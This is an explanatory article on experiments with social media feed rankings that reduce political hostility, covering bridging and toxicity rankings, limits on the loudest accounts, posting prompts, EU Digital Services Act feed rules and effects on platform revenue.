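The researchers estimate that American partisans' feelings normally take about three years to shift by two degrees. But their estimate of the increase in warmth after the experiment is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The changes in anger and sadness had faded by the final survey. In Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization*, the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, who was not involved in the experiment, says the effect on warmth might also fade, or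 might build up over time.

A 23% increase in hostile posts changed participants' feelings about as much as a 91% cut. This may be because the added posts matched the participant's own politics and so attacked the other side, while the posts that the extension pushed down came from both sides.

The 2024 version of the paper reported no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. According to *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, a ScienceBlog article, the version published in *Science* in 2025 found that participants whose feeds had fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, although they engaged at a slightly higher rate with those they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports the drop in time and likes.

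### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a much longer experiment, tested whether promoting constructive posts works as well as demoting hostile ones. Between September 2024 and February 2025, 9,386 Americans used a browser extension that altered their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. The researchers chose three new rankings through a competition, added two of their own, and randomly assigned each participant to one of the five or to the platforms' usual ranking.

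| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a conservative position | Not significant |
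| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources, matched to the reader's interests | −0.044 |

The effects are in standard deviations of an index that compares people's feelings about their own party with their feelings about the other. The average reduction across all five rankings was 0.027. On a 100-degree scale, the gap between participants' warmth towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. People felt slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own.

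Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic used this formula:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

"Bridging" is the average of the constructive qualities, and "persuasion" covers rhetoric such as scapegoating and moral outrage. Suppose a man writes a thoughtful post about his father's illness and ends by calling the other party's voters murderers. It might score 0.5 for bridging, 0.6 for persuasion and 0.6 for toxicity. A neighbour's notice about a lost cat might score 0.2 for bridging and 0 for the other two. Uprank Bridging would rank the post about the illness first. With the penalties, that post's score falls to −0.1 and the notice ranks first.

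This might explain why only the version with penalties had a significant effect. However, the two versions did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that the penalties were necessary. Add News worked about as well without moving hostile posts down, although participants did no better on a news quiz.

Average time spent changed little, falling by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit and rising by 19 seconds on X. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms overall, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting and that posts from strangers may have displaced ones people valued. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had no significant effect on experience, which makes it the most promising of the five.

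The experiment's main gap is that its published results show a change in attitudes but not how much less toxic content people saw. The researchers are leaving that measurement to a companion study. Support for political violence, empathy with the other party and well-being did not change significantly. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey. The extension also could not alter feeds on their phones, which would have weakened any effect.

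### Turning down the loudest accounts

A platform can also reduce hostility without scoring posts for toxicity, by limiting how much of a feed comes from a few accounts. Suppose someone follows 65 accounts. Five of them write 60 posts a day between them, 20% of them toxic. The other 60 write one post each, and 1% of those are toxic. The feed then contains 12.6 toxic posts out of 120, or 10.5%. If the ranking shows only 15 posts from the five busiest accounts, and 20% of those are still toxic, the feed contains 3.6 toxic posts out of 75, or 4.8%.

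Researchers at Northwestern University and the University of Chicago tested a ranking based on this idea, which they called "diversified extremity". They used Bluesky, which lets outsiders build their own feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans received a feed ranked this way, a chronological feed, or an engagement-based feed that imitated those of large platforms.

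Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement-based feed showed more toxic political content than the chronological feed did. Moral outrage and political content showed the largest increases, roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, gives a 57.3% increase in political posts after the election, so the 80% may apply only to outrage. The diversified feed contained less toxic content and moral outrage than the engagement-based feed before and after the election.

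The feeds also affected what people believed about others. People with the engagement-based feed overestimated how much their network disliked the other party. They also misjudged what their network thought of toxic posts, but the university's two articles contradict each other on the direction. In the Northwestern article, William Brady, who led the study, says that users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts. According to Kellogg Insight, users thought their network was less tolerant of such posts than it was. The Kellogg version fits better with Brady's explanation that toxic posts often draw objections, so people who see more fights conclude that others disapprove. Either way, people with the diversified feed judged these norms more accurately.

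After the election, users of the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based one. The engagement-based feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, and hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic posts. Brady argues that a small group writes and reacts to most of the extreme posts, and that ranking shows those posts to everyone else.

This supports limiting the loudest accounts, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that limit. Brady told Kellogg Insight that the team made no decisions about content, but the Northwestern article describes a ranking that also gave toxic posts a lower chance of appearing and constructive posts a higher one. If so, the feed combined two changes, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. Bluesky's users also lean left, so results might differ on a more politically balanced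 platform.

### Why switching ranking off may not undo its effects

Letting people turn off engagement-based ranking could reduce the spread of hostility, but an experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues suggests that this may come too late for people who have already used the ranked feed. Of the 4,965 participants, 76% were using the ranked feed at the start and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, so they could test the effects of both turning ranking on and turning it off.

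| | Ranking turned on | Ranking turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (weak) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | no clear change |
| Following conservative activists | +0.18 | no clear change |
| Hostility between parties | no clear change | no clear change |

The figures are in standard deviations, and "weak" means significant only at the 10% level. Among other changes, people who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime, and less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably.

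The researchers' explanation is that people keep following the accounts they discover through ranking. X's ranking showed more posts by political activists, and some users who switched to it began following conservative activists. The researchers found that posts by conservative activists would now be 28% more common in these users' chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

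In a hypothetical example, a woman follows 100 accounts that each post twice a day. Through the ranked feed, she finds and follows five activists who each post 20 times a day. When she switches to the chronological feed, the activists supply 100 of its 300 daily posts. She would have to unfollow them to get her old feed back.

This explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may have differed from the rest in ways that made them easier to influence. The data on followed accounts cover only 556 of them. The study did not measure toxic speech, so it is only indirect evidence about hostile accounts.

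### Prompts, buttons and reply settings

Other changes slow people down before they post. Twitter tested a prompt that asked people whether they wanted to reconsider when they were about to send a tweet its software classified as offensive. In *Reconsidering Tweets* (2022), Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico report a randomised experiment in which people who received these prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than a control group.

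Of every 100 prompted tweets, people sent 69 unchanged, revised 22 and abandoned 9. Many revised tweets were still offensive, so the overall drop in offensive tweets was smaller than one might expect from these figures. People who had received prompts also wrote fewer offensive tweets later, and the tweets that had triggered a prompt drew fewer offensive replies. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that hostile comments lead to more hostile comments.

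A prompt to reconsider has little downside for a platform and lets the writer decide whether to post. It probably works best on someone who has lost their temper, and worst on someone who means to be hateful. The classifier's mistakes also trigger prompts, so a gay man who uses a reclaimed slur with his friends may keep being asked to reconsider.

Changing the name of a button can affect which comments people reward. In *Like, Recommend, or Respect?* (2017), Stroud, Muddiman and Scacco gave people a news comment section with one of three buttons. People with a "respect" button clicked on more comments from political opponents than people with a "like" or "recommend" button. Someone may be unwilling to "like" a well-argued case for higher taxes but willing to "respect" it. If a platform ranked comments by these clicks, arguments that opponents consider fair could move up. But the experiment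 did not test such a ranking, or whether the button made anyone less hostile.

Authors can also limit who replies to their posts. Twitter gave everyone this option in August 2020, and said that it prevented an average of three potentially abusive replies while adding one potentially abusive quote. This suggests that some people who could not reply quoted the tweet instead, which would show their abuse to their own followers. Bluesky addressed this in 2024 by letting authors detach their posts from quotes. There is little public evidence on how much abuse that prevents.

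These controls also have drawbacks. A politician who allows replies only from friends avoids abuse but also correction. The controls can prevent critics from attaching an objection to a hateful post, though they may also keep those critics from spreading it.

Adding an extra step to sharing has a less certain effect on hostility. In October 2020, before the US election, Twitter opened the quote box whenever someone pressed the retweet button, to encourage people to add their own thoughts. Retweets and quotes together fell by 20%. But 45% of the quotes contained only a single word of agreement, and Twitter restored the old button in December. The company's figures covered all sharing, so they don't show whether sharing of hostile posts fell more than sharing of other posts.

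### The European rule on feeds without profiling

Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that is not based on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests. Under Article 27, a platform that offers several options must let people switch between them easily.

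A feed without profiling does not have to be chronological. A platform could comply by showing everyone in a country the same popular videos, which would still favour posts that attract many reactions. The rule therefore addresses personalisation more directly than hostility.

The first major court case on this rule came from the Netherlands, where the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta for making it hard to find and keep using the alternative feeds on Facebook and Instagram. In a statement quoted in BetaNews' *Meta could be forced to make massive changes to timelines*, the group said that Meta hid the option behind a logo, that people who chose it lost direct access to features such as private messages, and that the apps always reopened on Meta's profiled feed. It argued that Meta did this because the profiled feed carries more targeted advertising.

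On 2 October 2025, the District Court of Amsterdam ruled in favour of Bits of Freedom. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the court found Meta in breach of Article 27 of the DSA. Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* quotes the court as saying that a feed choice that does not persist "runs counter to the purpose of the DSA", which is to give users real control. Since 1 January 2026, Dutch users have been able to make a lasting switch to an alternative feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order, according to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom*.

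Meta appealed, but EDRi reports that the company withdrew all its substantive objections one working day before the hearing. On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the users' right to choose in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) and, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch court increases pressure on Meta over non-profiling social media feeds*, raised the maximum penalty for non-compliance from €5 million to €10 million. DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind and an example of private enforcement, because a campaign group, not a regulator, brought it.

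There are few public figures on how many Europeans use these feeds. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 24% of participants were on the chronological feed at the start, which suggests some demand when the option is a visible tab. But that 24% were regular users of X in the United States, and were older and better educated than those on the ranked feed. Uptake could be much lower where people must search for the setting.

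The Act also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create. In early November 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had not done this adequately. The Commission objects that TikTok treats repeated viewing of potentially harmful videos as a sign of interest and recommends more of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). Ströbele Romero's *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* (2026) reports that the Commission wants fundamental changes.

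TikTok disputes the finding. It could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover if the final decision goes against it. The Commission's examples are videos about sadness, isolation and body image, not hatred. The same reasoning could apply to people who linger on antisemitic videos, as testers did on Instagram, but the Commission has not made that argument here.

### Would down-ranking hide justified anger?

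Critics of these rankings object that they could demote protest along with abuse. Anger is often a reasonable response to mistreatment, and people who face discrimination have more reason to express it. Yet the Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranking penalised moral outrage even when a post insulted nobody. Stray and colleagues had a similar problem with a profanity score, which they dropped from that ranking because it flagged too many constructive posts.

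Diverse Approval has a more serious problem. Requiring broad approval works against minorities, who often need to raise issues that most people do not yet care about. The method used a language model to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable and engaging a post would be to an average Republican and an average Democrat, and a post needed at least 3 from both. Suppose a Black woman posts a video of police mistreating her brother, and the model gives it 5 for Democrats and 2 for Republicans. The ranking would replace her post with a milder one that scored 3 for both, even in the feeds of people who chose to follow her. The researchers also did not systematically check the model's scores.

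If a platform demoted every post flagged by an older toxicity classifier like Sap and colleagues', it would demote harmless posts by people who write in African American English at about five times the rate of harmless posts by people who write in white-aligned English.

Down-ranking deletes nothing, but that only partly answers concerns about censorship. Chenyan Jia, who worked on the X experiment with Piccardi, told Northeastern Global News in *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power* that the team left every post available because of those concerns. Participants could still scroll down to the flagged posts, but they saw 91% fewer of them, and about three-quarters of all participants noticed no effect on their experience. An activist whose posts were down-ranked in the same way might never find out.

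The usual ranking also silences people. In the British survey of young people from racial minorities, most of those interviewed had begun to avoid content about race because of the abuse they saw. Brady similarly describes people who stay quiet for fear of attack. A platform that leaves hostility alone therefore still affects who speaks, and which ranking is fairest depends on whether reducing hostile content or leaving it up silences people more often.

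Piccardi and colleagues demoted a post only if it had at least four of eight features, so anger alone would not be enough. Limiting the busiest accounts doesn't require judging content, but it could hurt an organiser who posts 50 updates during a protest. Before adopting any of these rankings, a platform could have people from the affected groups review a sample of demoted posts about racism and count how many were protest and how many were abuse.

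### Would platforms lose money?

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that hiding toxic posts on Facebook reduced the time users spent there and the number of ads they saw. Later experiments suggest that these losses depend on the platform and on what replaces the hostile posts.

| Change | Effect on use |
|---|---|
| Hiding toxic posts and comments | 9% less time on Facebook, no clear change on Twitter |
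| Moving hostile political posts down on X | Somewhat less time, fewer likes |
| Five prosocial rankings, on average | 22 seconds a day less on Facebook, 12 less on Reddit, 19 more on X |
| Chronological feed on X | Slightly lower engagement, weak evidence |
| Diversified feed on Bluesky | More enjoyment than with the engagement-based feed after the election |

The increase on X is surprising, because a platform that ranks posts to maximise engagement should lose engagement when outsiders reorder them. Four of the five rankings appeared to increase time on X, so the result does not depend on a single design, although the fifth, Diverse Approval, reduced it. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms do not always have to choose between what is good for society and what is good for business.

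Time spent on a platform is only a rough guide to revenue, however. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic content on Facebook, the number of advertisements people saw fell three times as much as the time they spent. The published results of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge don't include data on advertisements, so a ranking that barely changed the time people spent could still have cost Facebook money.

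Brady argues that platforms' focus on short-term engagement is starting to bring diminishing returns, as people begin to use social media less. If he is right, a feed that people enjoy more could pay for itself by keeping them as users for longer. The Bluesky experiment lasted eight weeks, which is too short to test this. A platform could test it by giving a random group of users the calmer feed for a year or two, then comparing how many stayed and how much advertising revenue they brought in with the same figures for other users.
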